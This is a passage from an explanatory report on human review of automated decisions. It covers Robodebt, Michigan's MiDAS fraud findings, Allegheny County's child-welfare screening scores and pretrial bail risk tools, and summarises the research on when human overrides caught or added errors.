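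The tribunal members were independent, could overturn a debt, and were right about the law. DHS followed their orders in each case, usually by finding other evidence of the person's income, but kept averaging income in all the others. The law required the head of DSS to apply government policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. If DHS thought a ruling was wrong, it should have referred it to DSS, which could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level.

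The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, but according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the cases would have become public if either department had appealed. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at DHS, admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read a 2017 ruling that such debts were not legally enforceable.

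In 2018 DSS received another ruling, in which the tribunal member had relied on an article by Professor Terry Carney, a former member of the tribunal, setting out several legal objections to averaging. DSS asked a law firm for advice, and in August the firm sent draft advice that averaging was not permissible. DSS never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

Two recipients, Masterton and Amato, took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. DHS tried to end Masterton's case by recalculating the debt as zero, which would have avoided a ruling on averaging. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers. He advised in September that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over the period. The government settled the Amato case, and the court declared that averaged income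 was not enough to prove a debt. On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that the government would stop raising debts from averaged income alone.

Appeals therefore protected some of the people who brought them, but protecting anyone else took more than two years and a court case. A tribunal member could decide Joanne's case but could not in practice change the instruction that produced it.

### Refunds and recommendations

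In May 2020 the government said it would refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin, and the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021. The Australian Prime Minister's press statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Fewer people received refunds, partly because some victims had not paid anything.

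None of these figures is an error rate, because the government refunded debts based on how it had calculated them, even if the person did owe something. The Royal Commission accepted that some people had been overpaid, since irregular earnings were hard to report accurately, but it is unclear how many owed enough to cover the cost of collecting it.

The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asks the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. Where departments automate decisions, people should have a clear way to seek review. Departments should explain on their websites, in plain language, that they use automation and how it works, and make the rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. The report also suggests a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

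Neither recommendation calls for an official to approve each decision. The emphasis on outside scrutiny makes sense, because DHS staff could see what the software was doing and the public couldn't. The Royal Commission also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-level social security rulings with significant legal conclusions, and that officials tell senior staff about important rulings. Such rules would have made it much harder in 2017 for DHS to lose individual cases quietly while keeping the scheme going. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, fully or in principle, in its *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

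### How MiDAS accused people of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The contract to build it was worth more than $47 million, and the agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud. MiDAS's exact process is not public, but Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reconstructs part of it from court documents and interviews with lawyers.

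MiDAS searched employers' and claimants' records and flagged people for possible fraud. It then sent each person a questionnaire through their electronic mailbox on the benefits website, which people who had stopped claiming had little reason to check. They had ten days to answer before the system sent a letter notifying them of a fraud charge. They then had 30 days to appeal, after which the state could start taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Michigan Public (2016) reports that the state could take up to four times the amount of the alleged fraud. The system also reopened cases, some from as early as 2007, according to Government Technology.

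Northern Express (2025) describes a claimant, Martin, who worked part-time while on unemployment benefit. She had to report her pay every week, but her employer paid her every two weeks, so she divided each payment in half. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, so the figures didn't match, and MiDAS classified this as fraud without any human review. Martin fought the case for a year and a half and learned the details of the claim against her only at the end.

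Fraud normally involves deliberate deception, and a difference between two sets of figures can't show that someone meant to deceive. An investigator could probably have settled the question with one telephone call. Of the harms in these schemes, false accusations of fraud are the kind that an ordinary human check would be most likely to prevent.

The state later re-examined 22,427 of the findings MiDAS had made on its own. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of them, or 93 per cent, were not fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gives the same percentage and says the system flagged 53,633 cases in all.

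Michigan's Auditor General had reported earlier in 2016 that only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that were appealed had survived. The state's review of more than 20,000 cases gave almost the same figure, although appeal results can be a poor guide to a system's accuracy. The Auditor General also found that many of the accused were never notified, so they could not have known to appeal within 30 days.

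### When staff took part

In August 2015 the agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases alone and allowed only trained staff to make fraud findings. It also began reviewing roughly 28,000 earlier cases in which the computer had identified fraud but employees had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim results for 14,454 of them. The agency upheld 7,582 findings and overturned 6,872, or 47.5 per cent.

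The error rate was about half as high when employees were involved, but their involvement may not explain the difference. Nobody assigned cases at random to the software or to staff, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The second review was also only about half finished. And "some level of staff involvement" could mean that an investigator interviewed the claimant or that a clerk pressed a key.

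Both percentages also leave out everyone whom the agency cleared before it made a finding, so they don't show how many false accusations its staff prevented. Suppose MiDAS flags 1,000 people, of whom 930 are innocent, and staff clear 867 of the innocent people and none of the guilty ones. That leaves 63 innocent and 70 guilty people, so about 47 per cent of the accusations are false, even though staff cleared 93 per cent of the innocent people. If MiDAS instead flagged 1,000 people of whom 475 were innocent, and staff approved every accusation, about the same share of accusations would be false, but staff would have cleared no one.

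Human involvement did not guarantee correct findings in Michigan. The state agency later overturned 6,872 findings in which staff had some part. It says that in 72 per cent of those reversals, or nearly 5,000 cases, it had originally averaged quarterly wage information. An employee who accepts an average as proof of what someone earned in a particular week will make the same mistake as the software. Robodebt had much the same problem, and the solution is to get the weekly figures, whoever decides the case.

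The later requirement for staff to review every fraud accusation doesn't seem to have solved all of the problems either. In Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021), a lawyer says he still gets daily calls from people with problems similar to the old ones. One claimant, Christian, said the state was taking nearly $300 from her benefits every two weeks for a disputed debt, although it had found that she had not committed fraud. The lawyer's calls cannot establish how common such cases are, but Christian's case shows that collection may continue after officials clear someone of fraud, unless somebody stops it separately.

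### Benefits cancelled after the law changed

A smaller Australian case is a more direct test of whether a human decision would have helped. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, jobseekers can lose their benefits for not meeting requirements such as attending appointments and job interviews. A 2022 law change gave human decision-makers more discretion over whether to cut off a payment. But nobody updated the mostly automated system for the change, and it went on cancelling payments for more than two years, as iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports.

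The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded in August 2025 that these cancellations were unlawful. Information Age's *Not lawful* reports that 1,009 people had their payments cancelled and that the finding mainly concerned 964 of them. The Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* explains that the other 45 lost their payments under a separate section of the law. InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* reports that the employment department had also failed to develop a safeguard that the law required for automated technologies.

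The case for human involvement is stronger here than in Robodebt, because the law required someone's judgement and the software did not allow for it. For example, someone who missed appointments because she was in hospital needed an official who could consider her reasons before her income stopped. The government could not easily argue that this would have taken too much work, since a thousand cancellations over two years is fewer than ten a week.

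But an official would have helped only if they knew that the law had changed. An official working from the old instructions would have made the same unlawful decisions more slowly. Some people whose payments were unlawfully cancelled might also have lost them anyway, since an official could have considered their reasons and still cancelled the payment. The Ombudsman found that jobseekers did not get the decision the law required, which is a harm even if the outcome would have been the same.

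The employment department accepted all of the Ombudsman's recommendations. In December 2025 the government announced funding for better safeguards, which DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes, and for compensating people harmed by the unlawful cancellations.

### Australia's unfinished law

More than three years after the Royal Commission reported, Australia still does not have the general law on automated decisions that it recommended. The Attorney-General's Department has held a public consultation, which drew 20 short survey responses and over 40 submissions, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* page. In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework for federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

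Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. OPAX's tracking page, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), lists it as before parliament and records no vote. According to the page's summary, the bill would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. Agencies would have to assess the risks of their systems, explain automated decisions to the people affected and keep humans accountable. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the bill would also make human oversight and rights of review mandatory.

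A ban on automating discretion would directly address the jobseekers' cancellations. It would have done less to prevent Robodebt, because income averaging was already unlawful when DHS adopted it. The explanations and risk assessments might have helped by giving outsiders evidence of the unlawful rule much earlier.

Australia's Parliament is also considering a narrower dispute over whether aged care assessors can override software. Since November 2025 the government has required assessors to use the Integrated Assessment Tool, which uses information they collect to determine how much funding a person qualifies for. When some people asked for a reassessment because their health had deteriorated, the tool put them at a lower level of support, and the assessors could not override it. A Senate inquiry heard that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate has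 passed a bill to make clear that such tools must support assessors' professional judgement and not replace it, but the lower house had not passed it when iTnews reported in July.

Unlike a case officer under Robodebt, an aged-care assessor has met the person and may know something important that the software has missed. Letting the assessor override the software could therefore do a lot of good. The number of review requests does not measure how often the software was wrong.

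Another bill would allow more automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. It would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", which include decisions that involve discretion or judgement. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, argues that the bill needs much better safeguards and would make automated decisions harder to review.

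People can also struggle to learn that software was involved. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that the Australian Information Commissioner's office reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four publicly disclosed doing so.

Carney, whose article had helped to expose the problem with averaging, later assessed whether the recent and proposed reforms would prevent another Robodebt in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission*. He concludes that they protect individuals better and have some promising but untested potential against system-wide harms. He thinks they do little about the more powerful structural causes.

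## Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County when the software went wrong

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer the child abuse and neglect hotline have worked with a computer-generated risk score since August 2016. For about the first year and a half, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. Unlike Robodebt and MiDAS, which had removed most of the officials who might have caught such errors, Allegheny left the final decision to its staff. Researchers later determined how staff had responded to the wrong scores.

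### Who calls and what the score predicts

Allegheny County receives reports about families from teachers, judges, family friends and sometimes divorced parents who accuse each other. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation when a report alleges abuse, such as physical or sexual abuse. For other reports, including those of neglect, truancy and parents' drug use, staff can either open an investigation, called "screening in" the report, or screen it out. About four-fifths of reports are discretionary in this way, according to the county's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024). The Associated Press (2017) reported more than 10,000 such calls in 2016 and noted that some reflected poverty rather than abuse. A needless investigation can traumatize a family, but screening out a true report can leave a child in danger.

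The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses the county's records on the people named in a report, such as earlier child-welfare cases, criminal history, mental health treatment and, until late 2018, public benefits. In its first version, one statistical model estimated the chance that the county would remove a child from home within two years if it investigated. A second estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if the county didn't investigate. The software turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20. Staff saw only the highest score across both models and all the children in the report, without an explanation or a list of the records behind it.

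*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff used the screening tool. A caseworker took the call, searched the county's records, assessed the danger to the child, recommended a decision and then ran the tool. A supervisor read the whole report, including the score, and decided. For most reports, the supervisor could depart from the score freely. But if any child's removal score was 18 or more, the software labelled the investigation mandatory. Only a supervisor could then screen the report out, and had to document the reasons.

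### What workers did with the wrong scores

The main fault was that some of the database queries supplying the models returned zero when the true figure was higher. In a hypothetical case, a teacher reports that a nine-year-old boy comes to school hungry. People have reported his family four times before, but the query returns zero, so the screen shows a score of 12 instead of 17. A worker who relies on that score may screen the report out, but opening the family's file would reveal the four earlier reports.

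De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the score each worker saw with the score the same models produced from the correct data. They left out reports the county had to investigate by law, reports about families already under investigation, and reports with no score on screen. This left 11,802 reports, with 27,575 records of individual children.

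To measure how closely workers followed the score, the researchers grouped reports by the score displayed. Within each group, they compared how often workers screened in reports whose score was right, too low or too high. Workers who relied only on the displayed score would have screened in all three kinds at the same rate.

Workers did not simply follow the displayed score when it was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. Among reports that should have had the mandatory label, they screened in about the same share whatever was displayed, even when the removal score shown was more than 12 points too low.

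The results for scores that were too high are weaker. Workers screened in 66 per cent of all reports with the mandatory label and 57 per cent of those given it by mistake. Below the highest scores, they treated overestimates much like correct scores.

Workers' decisions changed when the county introduced the tool, which suggests that the pattern did not arise because they ignored it completely. They still screened in about 45 per cent of reports overall, but the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent among reports whose correct score called for the mandatory label.

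This is unusually direct evidence that overrides can protect people from faulty software, because the researchers knew which scores were wrong. Helen Marsh's bank could not tell which of its refusals were. The researchers also had some evidence that it made sense for workers to depart from the scores. Among investigated families whose displayed score was 11 to 15, the county accepted for services more than half of those whose score was underestimated, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

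A "correct" score here is only the one that the models would have given with the right data, and it may still be a poor guide to a child's safety. The study shows that workers can make up for bad data, which is easier than making up for a bad model. It didn't measure whether any child came to harm. Accepting a family for services is another decision by the same agency, and nobody knows what the agency would have found if it had investigated the families that workers screened out.

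### A second look at the same fault

The same researchers re-examined the fault in a later paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). They point out that the fault did not affect families at random. A false zero makes no difference to a family whose true figure is zero, so the fault probably affected mostly families with long records.

Even after the researchers adjusted for the month, the worker and the type of allegation, workers screened in reports with underestimated scores more often than reports that had the same correct score but no error. The county also accepted more of these families for services, so their situations were probably more serious in ways that the score did not capture. Workers may have been responding to an alarming allegation without noticing that the software had missed part of the family's history.

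The later paper's findings on false alarms are less reassuring. Only 41 reports were given the mandatory label by mistake. If the earlier figure of 57 per cent is based on a similar number of reports, its margin of error is roughly 15 percentage points either way, and the difference from 66 per cent could easily be chance. Workers also seemed to screen in wrongly labelled reports more often than similar reports without the label, and the resulting investigations led to services less often. Fogliato and colleagues see this as a hint of automation bias, though the results did not meet their standard for statistical significance. So there is good evidence that workers protected children whom the software had scored too low, but little evidence that they protected families from a mistaken label.

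The overrides didn't fix the software, which kept producing wrong scores until December 2017. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the screen had shown the data behind each score. They add that workers might instead have trusted that data and stopped checking the original records.

### The gap between Black and white children

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions alone, with every discretionary report that scored 15 or more investigated and the rest screened out. In their first analysis, this policy would have led to investigations of 71 per cent of the Black children reported and 51 per cent of the white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the workers' actual decisions was 9 points.

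County staff then told the researchers that some of the data they had used contained errors, and sent a new set in April 2022. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in their *Extended Analysis*, repeated the calculations and got these results:

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool, 2015–16 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
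| Workers with the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone, 2016–18 (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

By departing from the score, the workers made the gap 10.8 points smaller than it would have been under the tool alone. But the gap was almost as small before the county introduced the tool, so the workers mostly prevented an increase that automating the decision would have caused.

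The hypothetical policy would also lead to more investigations overall, which could account for some of the difference. The screen shows the highest of several scores, so 58 per cent of children had a score of 15 or more. Fogliato and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the tool would screen in the same share of reports as the workers did. The tool would then have screened in 66 per cent of reports involving Black children and 51 per cent of the others, while the workers screened in 62 and 53 per cent. The gap would still be 15 points for the tool, compared with 9 for the workers.

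A smaller gap is an improvement only if the additional investigations of Black families would have been unnecessary. If they were needed, the workers left some children at risk. Cheng and colleagues tried to test this. They counted a decision to investigate as correct if the county removed the child within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months, and a decision to screen out as correct if neither happened. At first, 51.0 per cent of the tool's decisions were correct, compared with 46.5 per cent of the workers'. With the new data, the figures were 48.4 per cent for the tool and 50.4 per cent for the workers, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer claim that either was more accurate. The test is also partly circular, because an investigation makes removal more likely.

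### Why workers disagreed with the tool

In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors. Most of the workers were not trying to narrow the racial gap, and one supervisor called the reduction "not the intention, just the outcome."

Nine of the 13 said that the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, and too low if they had little. A family that pays for private therapy leaves fewer records with the county than one that relies on public clinics. In one case the tool gave the maximum score of 20 to a family with a long record, but the caseworker wanted to screen out the report because the child was already in custody. A summary of the research under the same title (GroupLens, 2022) describes a worker who thought that a prison term from ten years earlier was irrelevant to a family's present situation. Earlier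 research suggests that Black families have more contact with these public systems on average, so giving old records less weight would also narrow the racial gap.

Workers also said the tool did not properly consider what the caller alleged. A caseworker wanted to investigate a mother who was reportedly withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine, although the tool had put the report in its lowest risk category. Five caseworkers thought the data reflected racial bias among the people who report families. One described a white boy who needed nine root canals and whose dentist had not reported the family.

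The tool's predictions only partly matched what workers needed to know. Workers wanted to know whether a child was safe now, so they asked whether there was food in the fridge or a parent was on drugs. The tool predicted what the agency would do over the next two years. A worker could therefore accept the prediction and still have good reason to decide otherwise.

Their explanations may not be entirely right. The county says that receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 per cent of families. The interviews also took place three years after the decisions in the data, when staff were using a newer version of the tool.

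Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, which are better evidence of what workers consider when they decide. The caseworkers noticed very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too much on the past and lacked context, much as Allegheny's workers did. They were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. If Allegheny's workers behaved the same way, they may have avoided some errors by paying little attention to middling scores, but they would also have missed useful warnings when those scores were correct.

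### The county's reply and the tool's current status

The writer Virginia Eubanks and other critics argue that the tool is biased against poor families, and worry that the county could use it to replace staff. County leaders reply that the tool never makes the decision alone. They have also argued that not using it "might be unethical because of its accuracy". That argument is harder to defend now that the comparison between the tool and workers depends on which version of the data researchers use.

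The county's strongest evidence is an evaluation it commissioned from Stanford University researchers. The county reports that after it introduced the tool, staff investigated fewer low-risk families and more high-risk ones, and that repeat reports and removals from home fell. The racial gap shrank by an estimated 32 per cent for investigations, 92 per cent for case openings and 100 per cent for removals, but only the change in case openings was statistically significant. The county attributes the results to the tool together with other changes in policy and practice. The evaluation compared 2015–16 with October 2019 to March 2021. The later period included the first year of the pandemic, which the researchers tried to adjust for.

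Some other research supports the county. Rittenhouse (2026) found that the tool reduced racial gaps in screening and removals, and that this probably benefited both Black and white children. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool elsewhere, found that giving workers the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. But Fogliato and colleagues found no change in the racial gap after Allegheny introduced its tool.

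These studies compare workers who have a score with workers who don't. Their results are consistent with the finding that the tool alone would have widened the gap, because a score can help people who are still free to disagree with it.

Allegheny County still appears to use the tool. Its undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool in the present tense as designed to "support, not replace, professional judgment" and says the score estimates the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. An older version of the page described the score as predicting future involvement with child welfare, which is closer to what the models were built to do. Workers dispute that such involvement is the same as harm. One caseworker told Cheng and colleagues that most removals in these cases come from conflict between parents and children, not abuse.

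*The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an advocacy newsletter, reports that a federal inquiry into whether the tool discriminates against people with disabilities has been open since 2022 without public findings.

### What allowed workers to catch errors

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered most that workers could still consult the call and the county's own records. When the software counted earlier reports as zero, a worker could look up the real number. A second reviewer who sees only the score, or a summary of the same faulty data, would probably repeat the software's mistake.

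Allegheny's workers had time to check the records, and supervisors could ask for a preliminary visit to the family if a report had gaps. Staff also discussed difficult reports across their cubicles. An agency that used the score to justify doubling each worker's calls would lose much of this protection against software errors, even if its rules on overrides stayed the same.

Workers were also free to disagree with the score on most reports, and supervisors could and did screen out reports even when they carried the mandatory label. The hint of automation bias appeared in the reports where disagreeing took an extra step. With only 41 wrongly labelled reports, the evidence is weak, but it is a reason to be careful about making it harder to override the software than to agree with it.

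The studies can't separate the effects of these conditions. The workers had also learned to assess families before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well. They suggest that new staff may need training in how to use the original records, so that they don't rely too heavily on the score.

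## Judges who may depart from a bail risk score

Researchers could assess the overrides in Allegheny County because they knew which scores were wrong. Nobody knows this for the risk scores that many American courts use before trial. To find out whether judges improve on these scores, researchers have to compare the judges' predictions with the scores for the same defendants, and they can check those predictions only for defendants who were released before trial.

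### From a criminal record to a recommendation

Soon after an arrest, a judge or court commissioner decides on what terms the defendant can go free until trial. The judge may require only a promise to return, or may demand cash bail (money the defendant must deposit with the court) or add conditions such as regular check-ins. Some courts can also refuse release. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released, not how likely the defendant is to be guilty.

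*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions give to their judges. Its inputs are the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It produces scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court dates and the risk of new offences, along with a warning flag for violence. A second formula turns these into a recommendation about release and bail. Each jurisdiction adapts this formula to its own circumstances and values, so two counties could give a defendant the same scores but different recommendations. A judge can likewise accept the prediction and reject the recommendation.

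In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge may accept, modify or ignore the PSA's recommendation, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a hearing there for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases who had already missed one court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash, while the PSA recommended a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The commissioner called it "a close call" and followed the PSA. PBS Wisconsin reports that the man came to court two months later with no new crimes on his record, but broke his promise in October. Neither event proves the recommendation right or wrong, because the score only gives odds, which take many cases to test.

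### What nobody learns about people in jail

When a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, and Helen Marsh's bank faced it too with the applicants it refused. Because of these missing outcomes, the share of judges who did worse than an algorithm in one study of 62 could be anything from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on what the researchers assumed about the people in jail.

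If a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Suppose one judge releases 70 per cent of her defendants, and 10 per cent of those released miss court or reoffend. A second judge releases 80 per cent, with a misconduct rate of 11 per cent, and a third releases 90 per cent, with a rate of 12 per cent. Extending this trend suggests that the rate would be about 13 per cent if the court released everyone. This is an extrapolation, but a short one if some judges already release nearly everyone.

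Researchers can also show the score to the judge in a random half of cases. Suppose each half has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, the judge releases 700 without bail, of whom 600 behave and 100 don't. With it, she releases 720, of whom 615 behave and 105 don't. Nobody knows how many defendants in each half would have behaved if released, but the number should be about the same in both. So with the score, the judge must have demanded bail from about 15 fewer people who would have behaved. She also released 5 more who misbehaved, so she made about 10 fewer mistakes overall. This method measures the difference in mistakes between the two halves, but not the total in either.

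### Sixty-two judges and an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses the random assignment of judges to study 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's risk tool recommended detention for about 16 per cent of defendants. Judges released 54 per cent of these defendants and detained 12 per cent of those whom the tool would have released. In all, they overrode 18 per cent of its recommendations. "Detained" here includes defendants who did not pay the bail the judge set.

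A judge who releases more people will probably release more who misbehave, even if she predicts as well as anyone. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For each judge, let

- M be the share of the people she released who missed court or faced a new arrest,
- A be the share who would have done so if the algorithm had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores.

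The measure is M − A, and a positive result means the judge did worse than the algorithm. For example, if a judge releases 85 of 100 people and 14 of those released misbehave, M is 16.5 per cent. If only 12 of the 85 people with the lowest scores would have misbehaved, A is 14.1 per cent, and the judge did worse by 2.4 percentage points.

That was also the average difference in the study, equal to about 15 per cent of the misconduct rate among the people the judges released. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better, and that 69 per cent did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 still gives the 90 and 10 per cent figures.

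The 90 per cent is a share of judges, not of overrides, so a judge in that group may have made many good overrides. The estimate has a margin of error of about 12 points, and it stayed close to 90 when the researchers changed their assumptions. The claim about random choice is much less certain. Its margin of error is about 28 points, so the true figure could be around 40 per cent.

The researchers estimate that 14.7 per cent of all defendants would have misbehaved if the judges had released everyone, compared with 15.9 per cent of the people they did release. This would mean the judges detained people who were safer than average, but the first figure could be off by 2 points, so the two rates may not differ. Releasing everyone would also not have reduced the number of people who misbehaved. Of every 100 defendants, the judges released 83, and about 13 of those misbehaved. If they had released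 all 100, about 15 would have.

The judges' working conditions made it hard to override scores well. They generally decided before the hearing, from a written report. The defendant then appeared by video from jail, usually for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. The prosecutor was almost never there. By contrast, Allegheny's workers, who resisted many faulty scores, could look up the family's records and ask for more information. The bail results may therefore apply less to judges who hear both sides before they decide.

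### How the better judges differed

Some judges were consistently better than others. A judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64 after the researchers allowed for statistical noise.

To find out what the better judges did, Angelova and colleagues divided all 62 judges into two groups by how likely each was to have done worse than the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges are imprecise, so the better group probably includes some who didn't beat the algorithm. The two groups overrode the algorithm for defendants with similar recorded characteristics and did so about equally often, so a court that monitored only override rates could not have told the groups apart.

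The judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm left out, such as notes on a defendant's mental health. The researchers built a model that imitated the judges' decisions using only the algorithm's inputs. The better judges outperformed the model's imitation of them, which suggests that the additional information helped them. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so whatever they added seems to have been mostly noise.

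In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court data suggest that weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the warnings that pretrial officers had added to the report. Weaker judges set money bail more often, while better judges were more likely to require treatment or counselling. Weaker judges also began detaining more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant, released before trial, was accused of a serious violent crime. The additional detentions had no detectable effect on misconduct.

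It would be hard to pick out the better judges in advance. Experience, political party and a law degree made no clear difference. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this was one of eight traits tested and the margin of error is large, so it could be chance. Letting only the best tenth of judges override the score would require a court to know who they are. Angelova and colleagues suggest training judges to concentrate on the factors that the better ones use, but they have not tested whether that works.

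Public pressure doesn't seem to improve judges' bail decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

### Equal scores and unequal bail in Kentucky

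Kentucky required its judges to consider a risk assessment but let them decide for themselves. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, from 63 to 67 per cent, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

The recommendations did influence some decisions. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a period when Kentucky's judges received a recommendation in only some cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the risk predictions did not change, so any effect must have come from the recommendation. In marginal cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent.

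Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge, who can point out that she followed the official advice if a defendant commits a crime after release. Fear of blame can keep people from overriding software even when it does harm, but in Kentucky it encouraged judges to release defendants because the advice was lenient.

Black defendants benefited less from lenient recommendations. In slides on the study, Albright reports that judges departed from these recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. The Intercept (2020) describes a 2019 study that found this pattern among Kentucky defendants with moderate scores. The researcher Megan Stevenson told the outlet that judges treated "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants.

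Suppose 100 Black and 100 white defendants all have a moderate score, and the tool recommends release without cash bail for all 200. If judges demand cash from 40 of the Black defendants and 30 of the white ones, the whole gap comes from the judges' discretion. Discretion had the opposite effect in Allegheny, where staff kept the racial gap smaller than the tool alone would have made it. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of the judges made decisions with a smaller racial gap than the algorithm's.

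Two people with the same score may still pose different risks, and a judge may know something that the score leaves out. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) uses a stricter test by comparing the release rates of Black and white defendants who would be equally likely to misbehave if released. The Kentucky comparison does not match defendants this way. Still, to justify the gap there, judges would have needed information showing that Black defendants with moderate scores were riskier than white ones, and Stevenson's account describes judges interpreting the same label differently for the two groups.

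Judges can have good reasons to depart from a Kentucky score. The Intercept reports that the state's tool treated people without a permanent address as high risk. A manager at the Bail Project, which helps people who can't afford bail, said her homeless clients returned to court with the organisation's help. A judge who knew about that help could reasonably release them despite the score.

### Two randomised trials

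From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County gave the PSA to the commissioner, the prosecution and the defence in a random half of first hearings. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results. Giving the commissioner the PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. For example, among people who scored 5 for new offences, 45 per cent received a signature bond when the commissioner had the PSA, compared with 58 per cent without it. But 28 per cent of defendants in the PSA group and 27 per cent in the other committed new offences, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change either.

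Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guess. The first is that the PSA did not predict well in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The second is that bail itself may have little effect. They estimate that it would change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of defendants, so even perfect predictions could have improved little.

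Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the same trial in more detail in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). The judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in 30 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about 25 per cent when the judge had. When the two differed, the PSA's recommendation was usually harsher.

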